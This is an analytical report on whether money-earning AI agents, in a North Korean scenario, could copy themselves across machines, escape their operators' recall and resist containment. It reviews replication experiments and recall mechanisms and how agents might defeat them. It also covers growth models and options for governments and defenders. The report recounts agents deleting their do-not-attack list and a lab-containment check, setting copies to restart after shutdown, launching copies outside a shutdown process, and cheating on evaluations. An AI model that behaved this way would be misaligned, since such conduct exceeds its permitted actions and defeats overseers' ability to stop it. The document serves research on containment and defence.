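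Even the full design would have weak points, because only five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU hosts. Defenders could have stopped the remaining copies from planning by isolating those five and cutting the network's outside connections. That weakness would disappear if ordinary devices could run a capable enough model themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be only "months away" from copying themselves across smart ovens, televisions and vacuum cleaners, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. This is a forecast, and the Toronto worm's copies on smart devices still relied on a model running elsewhere.

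### Agents that removed their own safeguards

Some of the worm's unplanned behaviour is directly relevant to loss of control. The researchers had given it a list of addresses it must not attack, but at various points agents found the list and deleted the address they were about to target.

Another safeguard was supposed to stop the worm from starting outside the laboratory. This check did not recognise two of the operating systems in the test network, so new copies on those machines shut down with an error. Several times, the parent agent read the error, found the responsible code, deleted the check and started the copy, although nobody had told it to. In two runs, agents also set their copies to restart automatically if someone shut them down.

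No copy left the test network, because the key barriers were in the software that ran the virtual machines, where the agents could not reach them. A North Korean unit could build the same barriers around its own test machines, but not around other people's computers. Kimsuky would probably have to put any stop mechanism in the software around the model, and once its agents had spread, they could edit those files.

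Guan and colleagues report these incidents as anecdotes and give no rate, though some happened several times. The agents removed safeguards that were blocking their work at the time. They might leave alone a stop mechanism that had never blocked them, at least until somebody used it.

In one run, which the team left out of its main results, it accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords into the worm's code. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread quickly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the agents down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. The researchers had set up the 33 machines themselves. An operator trying to recall agents from other people's computers would know much less about where to look.

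### Copying the whole model

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the step that the Toronto team could only test separately. The researchers work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Their agent had to break into a server through a flawed website, find a password there, copy a model and its software onto the server, and start the model. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered questions.

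The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI have no access to their own parameters, so they copied the largest of the Qwen models instead. The results for the Anthropic and OpenAI models therefore measure skill at installing a model on a hacked server, not self-replication.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
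|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Anthropic's models went from 6 to 81 percent in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and the company has since released several stronger ones. The best open-weight model in the test, Qwen3.6-27B, was one of the smallest. It runs on a single GPU and did as well as GPT-5.4.

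Refusals make the rates harder to interpret. The largest Qwen model refused in 62 percent of its runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7 percent of all runs. A worm can't spread through an agent that refuses, but a determined operator could remove much of this obstacle. Air and colleagues found that the refusals were inconsistent and that describing the task differently could get round them.

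### Three hops in a row

A worm's copies must be able to copy themselves. Air and colleagues saved the servers that the largest Qwen model had set up and used them as starting points for attacks on new servers with different flaws. They call each step from one machine to the next a hop.

| Hop | Runs | Refusals | Copied the model's files | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate with refusals |
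|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 77 | 9 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| 2 | 114 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 421 | 327 | 16 | 6 | 6% | 1% |

With one attempt at each hop and no refusals, the chance of completing all three is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in 1,000. If refusals count as failures, the chance falls to about one in 11,000.

If an agent can make ten attempts at each hop, its chances of success rise to about 88, 60 and 48 percent, which gives it about a one in four chance of completing all three. These figures assume that earlier failures don't affect the chance of success on later attempts, and that no defender notices the failures and intervenes.

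Nearly all of the decline across hops came after agents had copied the model's files, when they had to get the model running. All nine sets of copied files led to a working model at the first hop, but only 10 of 22 did at the second and 6 of 16 at the third. Better installation software might fix much of that. The copies themselves do not appear to get worse with each hop. Excluding refusals, agents gained full control of the server in 64 percent of runs at the first hop and in more than 90 percent at the later ones, and they copied the model's files at almost the same rate each time.

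Air and colleagues also ran one chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first machine and did not intervene again. At each hop, the agent found and exploited a different flaw, copied itself to the next machine, and passed the instruction to the new copy. The chain completed three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

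This was a single demonstration, so it does not establish a success rate. If the model's 33 percent rate on the first test server held at every hop, the model would complete a chain like this about once in 27 tries. The researchers had also laid out the route by putting the next target's address in a file on each machine. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with a suitable GPU.

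Air and colleagues published their test software, so other researchers can check their results. The Toronto team withheld its worm's code to avoid helping criminals and plans to give vetted researchers access. Until then, outsiders have to rely on the team's account.

### Would defenders notice?

Neither experiment included defenders who responded. The Toronto team deliberately gave its worm no means of hiding, so it left obvious traces. Palisade's target servers had no firewall or intrusion detection and stored the passwords the agent needed, which real websites rarely do.

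In Fortune (2026), the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out that a worm with its own model has to move very large files, which security teams could detect. The largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, enough to fill a fast office connection for around a quarter of an hour. O'Reilly expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models get smaller. The transfers may also be harder to notice at companies that work with AI, which move files of this size all the time and whose servers are the most likely to have suitable GPUs.

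Air and colleagues estimate that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. That comparison probably makes defenders look slower than they would be against such a worm, because the ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions, where attackers usually try to avoid notice. An agent that scans a network, fails repeatedly and takes over an expensive GPU is much more conspicuous.

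### Copying without being told to

Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry less about AI suddenly getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. The two concerns overlap in the North Korean scenario, because the state would deliberately release agents to earn money but might never mention copying. The worm experiments do not show whether such agents would start copying themselves.

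An experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, told agents to keep an online service available while an automatic process repeatedly shut down parts of it. The service was the agent itself, and the instructions did not mention copying. In 18 of 21 model configurations, the agent started at least one extra copy in some trials. In seven, it sometimes set up a separate installation that the shutdown process did not affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 percent of trials. Many of the others kept adding copies where the process would remove them.

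The agents already had permission to manage the system, and adding copies is a normal way to keep a service running. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents would defy an operator, but better evidence that an agent with a standing goal, such as to keep earning money, may copy itself when a shutdown threatens that goal. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

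*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) reported a test of whether models can write the code for their own replication. Five of nine flagship models wrote code that produced working copies, which could also copy themselves. So did two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, the model that completed Palisade's chain. None of the eighteen smaller models the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded.

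An operator can write the replication code in advance, which makes that result less reassuring. The Toronto team did this after its model kept making mistakes when installing copies. With ready-made tools for the routine steps, the agents started a working copy on 88 percent of the machines they had taken over.

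## From a money-earning agent to copies nobody commands

Researchers have shown that agents can copy themselves onto undefended machines when instructed to. In the North Korean scenario, a unit would also have to give its agents a goal of earning money, let them obtain their own computing power, and either tell them to copy themselves or fail to prevent it. It would then have to lose its means of commanding some copies, and those copies would have to survive without the unit. This sequence is a projection, and some steps are much better supported than others.

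In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described agents that acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. *The Closing Window* (2026), which draws on that work, adds that some such agents might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, stealing a model's parameters, installing the model on new machines, and staying there for long periods. The five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat, but they could do many of the parts and were improving rapidly. A North Korean unit with an open-weight model would not need to steal the parameters, because they are already public.

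The most detailed account of how an operator could lose control is in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, published in March 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The paper concerns agents that can do the work of about ten experienced hackers over several months. Simple thefts from individuals would not require an agent that capable.

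### A goal of earning money

To survive without its operator, an agent that rents its hardware must earn more than it costs to run. A suitable GPU rents for about $24 to $48 a day. In three months, the group HexagonalRodent copied wallets holding $12 million. If 31 people shared that, each gained access to as much as $4,300 a day. An agent that stole one hundredth of that amount could roughly pay for its GPU. But the group probably stole much less than the wallets held, and its members had managers and fake companies supporting them. Nobody has publicly shown an agent supporting itself through theft for months.

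Receiving money is the easy part, because a program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification. Ee and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, an experimental language model with an online following. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000, and it became a millionaire on paper by promoting a cryptocurrency that a stranger had created. Its novelty probably contributed a lot to this success, so later agents may not receive similar gifts.

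Sending stolen money home is harder. Ee and colleagues call laundering the key constraint on criminal income, and North Korea relies heavily on Chinese traders for it. An agent that only has to pay for its own servers can avoid much of the laundering, because some companies accept cryptocurrency for GPU rental. If it lost contact with its operator, it could therefore be unable to send money home but still able to pay for its servers.

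Remote jobs would be a less reliable source of income for an agent operating on its own, because the wages would stop if police arrested the person looking after the company laptop.

### Permission to obtain computing power

A unit has a practical reason to let agents find their own servers. Hosting companies shut down servers that criminals use, and replacing them by hand is tedious and interrupts the income.

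Agents might also take computing power without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of such unauthorised activity inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that agents might act this way because training rewards them for solving problems by whatever means they can find. It quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". An agent that needs more computing power to meet an earnings target would have a similar reason to take it, although secretly renting a server is quite different from cheating on a test.

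*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a program that can already rent new servers with Bitcoin and copy itself onto them. It runs on ordinary servers, whereas a capable language model usually needs a GPU. Ee and colleagues found one supplier that rents GPUs to agents paying in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) and advertises hundreds of high-end chips. The big cloud companies have far more chips, but they check customers' identities, and the agents in the 2025 tests struggled to get past such checks.

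An agent could avoid the checks by stealing the password to someone else's cloud account. Ee and colleagues consider this one of the easiest routes. The cloud company may notice the sudden rise in use and cut the agent off, so the agent would need many accounts and have to keep replacing them.

Copies could also run on cheap household devices, though slowly. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes an October 2026 study in which Anthropic's researchers linked 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a mid-sized model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about two pages of text an hour. In a separate test, an agent using a model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The researchers treat that result as an upper bound because they had left a way in that needed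 no password. They wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

There is good evidence that agents could obtain some computing power, but much weaker evidence that they could keep enough of it for months while companies tried to remove them.

### Copying

The laboratory experiments are good evidence that this step is possible. In the real world, the population would grow only if the agents also made copies faster than they lost them.

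Agents that copy themselves are at a disadvantage because of their file size. WannaCry's program took up 3.6 megabytes, while even a compressed model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, more than 5,000 times as much. But an agent that uses a popular open-weight model can carry only its software, instructions and notes, and download the model again from a public website. It can also leave dormant copies in unused cloud accounts, to start up if the active copies disappear, so deleting every running copy might not eliminate the agent.

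The unit could keep track of its agents by requiring each new copy to report its location before starting work. A list of locations would make the copies much easier to recall, but it would also show anyone who seized the unit's server which machines to clean. A secretive operator might therefore decide not to keep the list.

### A broken command link

A unit could lose its link to the agents through neglect, as the PlugX hackers may have done. Ee and colleagues focus on three other ways to lose control, in which the agents may still receive orders but no longer do what the operator wants.

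| Route | What goes wrong | How it might happen to a North Korean unit | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agents pursue something other than what the operator intended | Agents told to increase a wallet's balance treat payments to the state as losses | Agents exceeded their instructions in 2026 |
| Adversarial exploitation | An outsider manipulates the agents' inputs, messages or memory | A rival gang plants text that persuades the agents to pay into its own wallet | Researchers have hijacked agents with planted text |
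| Multi-agent failure | Agents that work properly alone produce errors together | One agent wrongly marks the unit's server as hostile, and the others copy the entry | Automated trading systems worsened the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 |

Misalignment has the most direct evidence, because real agents have gone beyond their operators' wishes, though those operators could still switch them off. The flash crash is a much looser comparison, since trading programs are not agents that copy themselves. Neglect has the strongest precedent and does not require especially capable agents.

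According to Ee and colleagues, a day's loss of control would become a lasting threat only if the agents also kept their goals from drifting and resisted the developer's attempts to regain control. They would have to have no kill switch, disable theirs, or have a developer who refused to use it. An operator who merely refused would, strictly speaking, still have control, because one order could end the thefts.

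The requirement to resist recall may be easier to meet than it sounds. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the same report, points out that agents built to defeat an enemy's defences would also be the most likely to have the skills to avoid shutdown.

### Why an operator might leave out a recall mechanism

An enemy could also use a recall command, as happened with PlugX's self-delete command. A North Korean unit that studied the case might conclude that its agents would be safer without one.

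A cryptographic signature solves part of this problem. If the agents obey only orders signed with a secret key, an enemy who captures the command server can't forge those orders. The unit could still lose the key, or a defector could hand it over. To limit the damage, the unit could use a separate key that can only stop the agents. Whoever stole that key could end the income but could not order the agents to rob North Korea's own wallets.

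Signatures do not help if the agents remove the software that checks them, as some of the Toronto agents did with other safeguards. Ee and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The operator could train a hidden trigger into the model, so that a secret input shuts it down, or install a monitoring agent with greater privileges that destroys the main agent if it behaves abnormally. Both ideas are largely untested. Kimsuky has shown no sign of being able to train a model, so it cannot use the hidden trigger for now. Even if it could train one, the unit would have to deliver the secret input to every copy without revealing who sent it.

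An expiry date would avoid the delivery problem. Stuxnet's makers gave their worm one, and a North Korean unit could set its agents to stop after 30 days unless they received a new signed permission. But defenders could then stop all the agents by blocking the renewals, so a unit that wanted its agents to keep earning through interruptions would have a reason to leave the expiry date out.

Military planners may face a stronger version of this temptation. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy cuts a state off from the internet or destroys its leadership. They think it would appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear forces, and they expect states to deploy such agents before fully testing them. North Korea already has nuclear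 weapons, and agents that steal money do not need to retaliate. But the operator of either kind of agent would want it to keep working after it loses contact with headquarters, which makes it harder to recall.

The dilemma is less severe for money-earning agents than for weapons. If an enemy stole a key that could stop the agents but do nothing else, North Korea would lose some income and could release new agents with a new key. A cautious leadership would probably accept that risk, but a small team whose managers judge it by its wallet balance might prefer to skip the work of building in a key.

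### Illustration 1: growth against removal

Suppose the agents add 10 percent to their number each day but lose 5 percent to defenders, hosting companies and unpaid bills. These rates are invented to illustrate what a clean-up would have to achieve. The population grows by 5 percent a day and doubles in about 14 days (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.05). If a large police operation then deletes 99 percent of the copies and the daily rates stay the same, the population recovers in about 92 days (the natural logarithm of 100, divided by 0.05).

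| Copies removed each day | Change in population | After a one-off deletion of 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Doubles in about 14 days | Recovers in about 92 days |
| 10 percent | Stays level | Stays at 1 percent of its old size |
| 12 percent | Halves in about 35 days | Keeps shrinking |

Raising daily removal from 5 to 12 percent does more in the long run than deleting nearly everything once, but only if the higher rate continues. The American warrants against PlugX covered about 128 days. Removing 12 percent a day for that long would cut this population by about 92 percent. If removal then fell back to 5 percent, the population would recover in about 51 days.

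*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) gives the general rule that a population of agents grows if κ × q is greater than μ. Here q is the chance that an agent's attempt to add to the population succeeds, κ is the average number of agents each success adds, and μ is the share of agents that disappear in the time an attempt takes. If each agent makes one attempt a day, each success adds one copy, and 5 percent of agents disappear daily, the population grows only if more than one in 20 attempts succeeds.

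Cooperation would change this result. If larger groups are better at breaking into machines, q rises with the size of the population. The population can then have a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows. A clean-up that deleted 99 percent of the copies might push the population below that size, and the survivors would die out instead of recovering. An operator could also turn a shrinking population into a growing one just by releasing more agents. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents cooperated in a related way, using an internal message board to share security holes and coordinate attacks.

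Crawley and Tanaka present this as a simple model, not a forecast. They assume that the agents never run short of machines and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, both of which favour the agents.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that fresh releases can also sustain a population that would otherwise die out. At 12 percent removal, the population in the illustration shrinks by 2 percent a day. If the unit released ten new agents every day, the population would settle at about 500, because 2 percent of 500 is ten. A unit could do this unintentionally if it kept replacing agents that disappeared. If some of the replacements then stopped obeying orders, the unit would be maintaining a population it could not fully control.

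### Illustration 2: money kept against money sent home

Suppose now that a new copy costs $200 to set up and that each copy has $20 a day left after running costs. If it sends half of that to the state, it saves $10 a day and can pay for another copy after 20 days, or after 10 if it sends nothing. For now, assume that nobody removes any copies.

| Day | Copies, if each sends half home | Total sent to the state | Copies, if each sends nothing |
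|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | $200 | 4 |
| 40 | 4 | $600 | 16 |
| 60 | 8 | $1,400 | 64 |

This could happen without any agent wanting independence, because copies that keep their money have more to spend on new ones. If one agent in a hundred stopped paying the state and passed that change on to its copies, there would be as many non-payers as payers after about 133 days. By then there would be nearly 20,000 copies, which may be more than the agents could find machines for. But the state's daily income would also have risen about a hundredfold, so anyone watching the wallets would see no sign of trouble.

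Partial removal could make matters worse by gradually eliminating the agents that still send money to their operator and leaving those that don't. If defenders deleted 5 percent of all copies a day, the number of payers would halve about every 45 days, because they reproduce too slowly to replace their losses. The number of non-payers would still double about every 36 days.

### Where disobedience could come from

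A serious objection to the second illustration is that if every copy has the same model, software and instructions, every copy should send half its money home. Cadotte explains that selection requires differences that copies inherit and that affect how many further copies they make. Exact copying produces no such differences.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* describes a system in which each tiny model trains its successor and generates the successor's code, with occasional errors that act as mutations. An agent that copies an ordinary model file to another server has no such source of variation, and it can check that the two files are identical.

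But the model file is only part of the agent. Cadotte gives the example of coding agents that inherit their parent's instructions and working notes and can revise them. An agent could drop the instruction to pay the state when it summarises its notes, or an outsider could plant a false instruction there. If the state's wallet stopped accepting payments, an agent could save the money instead and record that as its new routine. The Toronto agents' edits to their own safeguards show that such changes can happen, but nobody has shown altered copies reproducing faster and so spreading the changes through a population of agents.

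The objection also does not address the most sudden way North Korea could lose control. If the agents are identical copies of a model that tends to ignore stop orders, they may all ignore such orders from the start.

### Would the population last?

Ee and colleagues think the first agents to escape could run out of money before doing much damage. An agent with $200 in reserve could rent a GPU for only four to eight days after its income stopped. Agents on stolen machines would not have to pay rent, but the owners could remove them at any time.

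Drift could also end the threat, because an agent whose goals changed gradually might stop stealing or stop copying itself. Ee and colleagues note that drift could equally make agents more dangerous, and there is no good evidence about which is more likely. Selection would favour copies that kept reproducing, but those copies would not necessarily keep stealing as much or doing as much harm.

Competition would also limit growth. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, and other people's agents may soon look for the same poorly protected GPUs. As the easiest machines filled up or their owners secured them, new copies would become harder to place, so the steady growth in both illustrations could not continue indefinitely.

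Ee and colleagues describe an outcome between extinction and runaway growth, in which the agents become a permanent nuisance they call the "roaches of the internet". The agents would overrun unprotected machines, but constant pressure from the authorities would stop them from spreading much further, much as police contain cybercrime without ending it. This is plausible because large botnets have survived for years despite repeated takedowns. But the agents would still have to support themselves, and the researchers doubt that they could if machines were scarce or rival agents were better at taking them.

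A new method that let agents keep learning from experience could upset this balance, although defenders might benefit too. Ee and colleagues think few strong states would knowingly shelter such agents, but that North Korea might, because it could profit from them.

The balance would also depend on defenders continuing the work after public attention moved on. In the first illustration, the population doubles in two weeks if daily removal falls from 10 percent to 5 percent.

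## Who would be able to contain the agents

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, asked officials and analysts how they would respond to AI agents that nobody controlled. The participants wanted help from China and private companies but had no plan for getting it. Runaway North Korean agents would pose a similar problem, because hosting firms, cryptocurrency exchanges, software vendors and police could each stop only some copies. As of early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have named a body to lead the containment effort.

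### A rehearsal in Washington

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

The players first heard about a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

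The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the players wanted to know who was responsible before committing to a response.

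They also looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had started taking over factories. Players in all four runs now wanted international cooperation, including with China, and a way to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they did not know what would work. Many thought the agents had already spread too far for an effective response.

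The players also had no tested way to shut down selected machines, no detailed list of which systems to disconnect first, and no prepared channel for talking to Beijing about a rogue AI. They needed people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model, but most of them work for private companies. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that any response would rely on.

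The exercise is evidence of what experienced officials would find missing in a severe loss of control, at least on the American side. It is not evidence that one is likely, because RAND wrote the scenario to explore such an event. The agents in the exercise also killed people within hours, whereas agents that stole small sums from many victims might go unnoticed by the president's advisers for months.

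### When the evidence points to Pyongyang

Runaway North Korean agents would complicate attribution in a way the exercise did not cover. Investigators might find North Korean wallets, tools and spellings in the agents' files and correctly conclude that Pyongyang had released the agents, but they still wouldn't know whether Pyongyang could stop them.

If North Korea could not stop its own agents, retaliation would not stop them either. Sanctions or a counterattack might deter another release, but an attack on the hacking unit's servers could destroy the last working way to send a stop order. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Here, governments would also need to know whether the operator still had control of the agents.

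North Korea would probably deny involvement, as it did after WannaCry. The denial could be a lie, or it could be true if a criminal gang had copied North Korean tools or taken over agents that a North Korean unit had abandoned. Officials might also issue a false denial that they believed, because a small team had released the agents without telling the leadership. A foreign government that assumed these officials were lying might threaten the only people able to find that team.

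If the agents kept stealing but stopped sending money to wallets linked to North Korea, that would be some evidence that they had escaped its control. But North Korea might have switched to wallets that investigators had not identified.

It might be more useful to ask Pyongyang privately for the key that signs stop orders, without requiring it to admit anything. China seems the most plausible go-between, because North Korea depends on Chinese traders and Beijing would not want the agents in its own networks. The back channel that the players wanted could also carry this request. The key would be useless if the unit had never built a stop mechanism or the agents had removed it.

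### Who controls what

Without Pyongyang's help, defenders would have to remove the agents' machines, money and ways of breaking in. Different organisations control each of these.

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and hosting companies | Suspend accounts and switch off rented machines | Stolen machines in other people's offices and homes |
| Model developers | Close accounts and warn other companies | Models that anyone can download |
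| Cryptocurrency exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Freeze coins that they hold or issue | Bitcoin in an agent's own wallet |
| Software vendors | Fix flaws in their products | Weak passwords, careless settings and owners who don't install the fix |
| Internet providers | Block traffic to known addresses and isolate infected networks | Destinations hidden by Tor |
| National cyber response teams | Warn victims, share technical details and coordinate repairs | Machines whose owners do not respond |
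| Police and courts | Seize servers and, with legal authority, delete software remotely | Machines in countries that do not cooperate |

Hosting companies have the most direct power over agents that rent their hardware. They can first slow a suspicious account and later cut the power to a group of machines. A physical switch is safer than a digital one if the agents are good at hacking. But when even the largest cloud companies check a new customer's identity, they mostly confirm that the customer can pay.

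Model developers have little power over agents that use an open-weight model, but defenders who know which model the agents use can download it and look for inputs that confuse it or make it stop. The defenders would then have to put those inputs where the agents would read them, and the software around the model might filter them out.

Exchanges and other companies can act quickly, as they did after the Binance theft, but in that case they had a single enormous theft to trace. Thousands of agents stealing small amounts and spending them on servers within days would be much harder to track. Freezing North Korea's wallets would cost the state money but wouldn't affect agents that no longer paid it.

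Software vendors would have to issue many patches, whereas one was enough against WannaCry. System owners can take weeks to install even urgent patches because they first have to check that nothing will break. A hospital can't simply switch off its medical systems to update them.

National borders would limit police, as they did in the PlugX clean-up, but police would not have the shared address and delete command that made that clean-up possible. For each kind of agent, they would have to develop a safe way to remove it and then persuade a court that doing so would not damage the computer owner's files.

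### Finding the agents

Each of these organisations would see only part of the problem. A hosting company might notice an odd customer, an exchange some small deposits, and a victim a series of failed logins. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues expect attacks by AI agents to be far harder to detect than traditional ones and propose five remedies.

| Proposal | How it would work | Whose cooperation it needs |
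|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Legitimate agents carry credentials that critical infrastructure operators can verify | Infrastructure operators and the companies that run legitimate agents |
| Honeypots | Decoy systems attract hostile agents and record their methods | Any defender can set one up |
| Automated sorting of alerts | AI picks out the most important warnings | Any defender can use it |
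| A standard format for alerts | Model providers report hostile agents in a consistent way | Model providers |
| An Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | Model and cloud providers detect attacks at their source and disrupt them together | Model and cloud providers, ideally in many countries |

None of the five requires North Korea's consent, and a single country could introduce the first three for its own networks. Honeypots look especially promising, because a badly protected server with an expensive GPU could attract agents that need computing power. But a honeypot shows only that agents are active and how they work, not where all the other copies are.

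The exchange could do more, because its members could also close accounts and switch off machines. It would work best against agents that use commercial models and large cloud companies, which a North Korean unit has good reason to avoid. It could also miss agents running in China and Russia if hosting companies there didn't join. The Chinese and Russian governments might refuse to help the United States against North Korea, but WannaCry hit both countries badly, and runaway agents could give them their own reasons to cooperate.

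Better detection would not give defenders the authority to shut the agents down. If they traced a hundred copies to a data centre in a country whose government refused to act, they could block the data centre's traffic, but the copies would keep running.

### Three last resorts

A government that could not get enough cooperation might consider acting alone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States could conceivably carry out by itself, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It covers their use only against an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity and to the survival of the US government.

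The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. Large data centres may have similar protection, so the pulse might wreck the power grid but leave many of the AI's computers intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war.

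Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard to do. Vermeer considers three methods:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Disabling the domain name system.** This system translates website names into numerical addresses, and 12 organisations run the root servers at its top. Nine are American, which makes this the more practical method. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI that knew the numerical addresses wouldn't need the system.
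- **Cutting physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise to eradicate it without the internet. In the North Korean scenario, agents with their own copy of the model could wait until the connection returned and then resume stealing.

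The third option is to send other AI tools after the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter/killer's makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find its own hardware. Without tight restrictions, the hunter/killer might become a second AI that nobody could control, but those restrictions might also make it too weak to win. A kill switch would help its makers stop it afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

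Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative. They would also have to run on other people's computers around the world, the same problem that made Sekoia reluctant to delete PlugX on its own.

An electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown would do far more harm than agents that steal cryptocurrency. Vermeer concludes that governments would have to rely on acting quickly with partners, which they need to plan in advance.

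### When does a theft become an emergency?

Even governments with a plan would need to know when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and governments had no common way to analyse one. The paper recommends a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it and regular exercises. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone notices.

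Money-earning agents would be especially likely to stay below a threshold based on damage. At HexagonalRodent's rate of copying wallets, a group would need more than two years to gain access to $100 million, and police in many countries might record the losses as thousands of unrelated thefts. A threshold based on replication would work better, because a single confirmed case of agents replicating outside a laboratory would be a serious warning, however little they had stolen.

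*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for deciding how strongly to respond. It separates accidental incidents, in which connected systems unintentionally get out of control, from adversarial ones, in which an AI works against human control. Accidental incidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading during a crash. Adversarial ones call for measures that officials escalate step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

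North Korean agents do not clearly fit either category, because their operator might lose control by accident but the agents would still try to evade defenders. The adversarial measures therefore seem more suitable. Gruetzemacher's closest example is a "swarm" of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices and are collectively hard to eradicate.

| Class | Measures against an adversarial AI | Likely effect on money-earning agents |
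|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of individual systems, up to one data centre | Removes some copies, one host at a time |
| 1 | Shutdown of groups of data centres or parts of networks, coordinated between countries | Removes many rented copies but may miss those on household devices |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure | Causes far more harm than the thefts |

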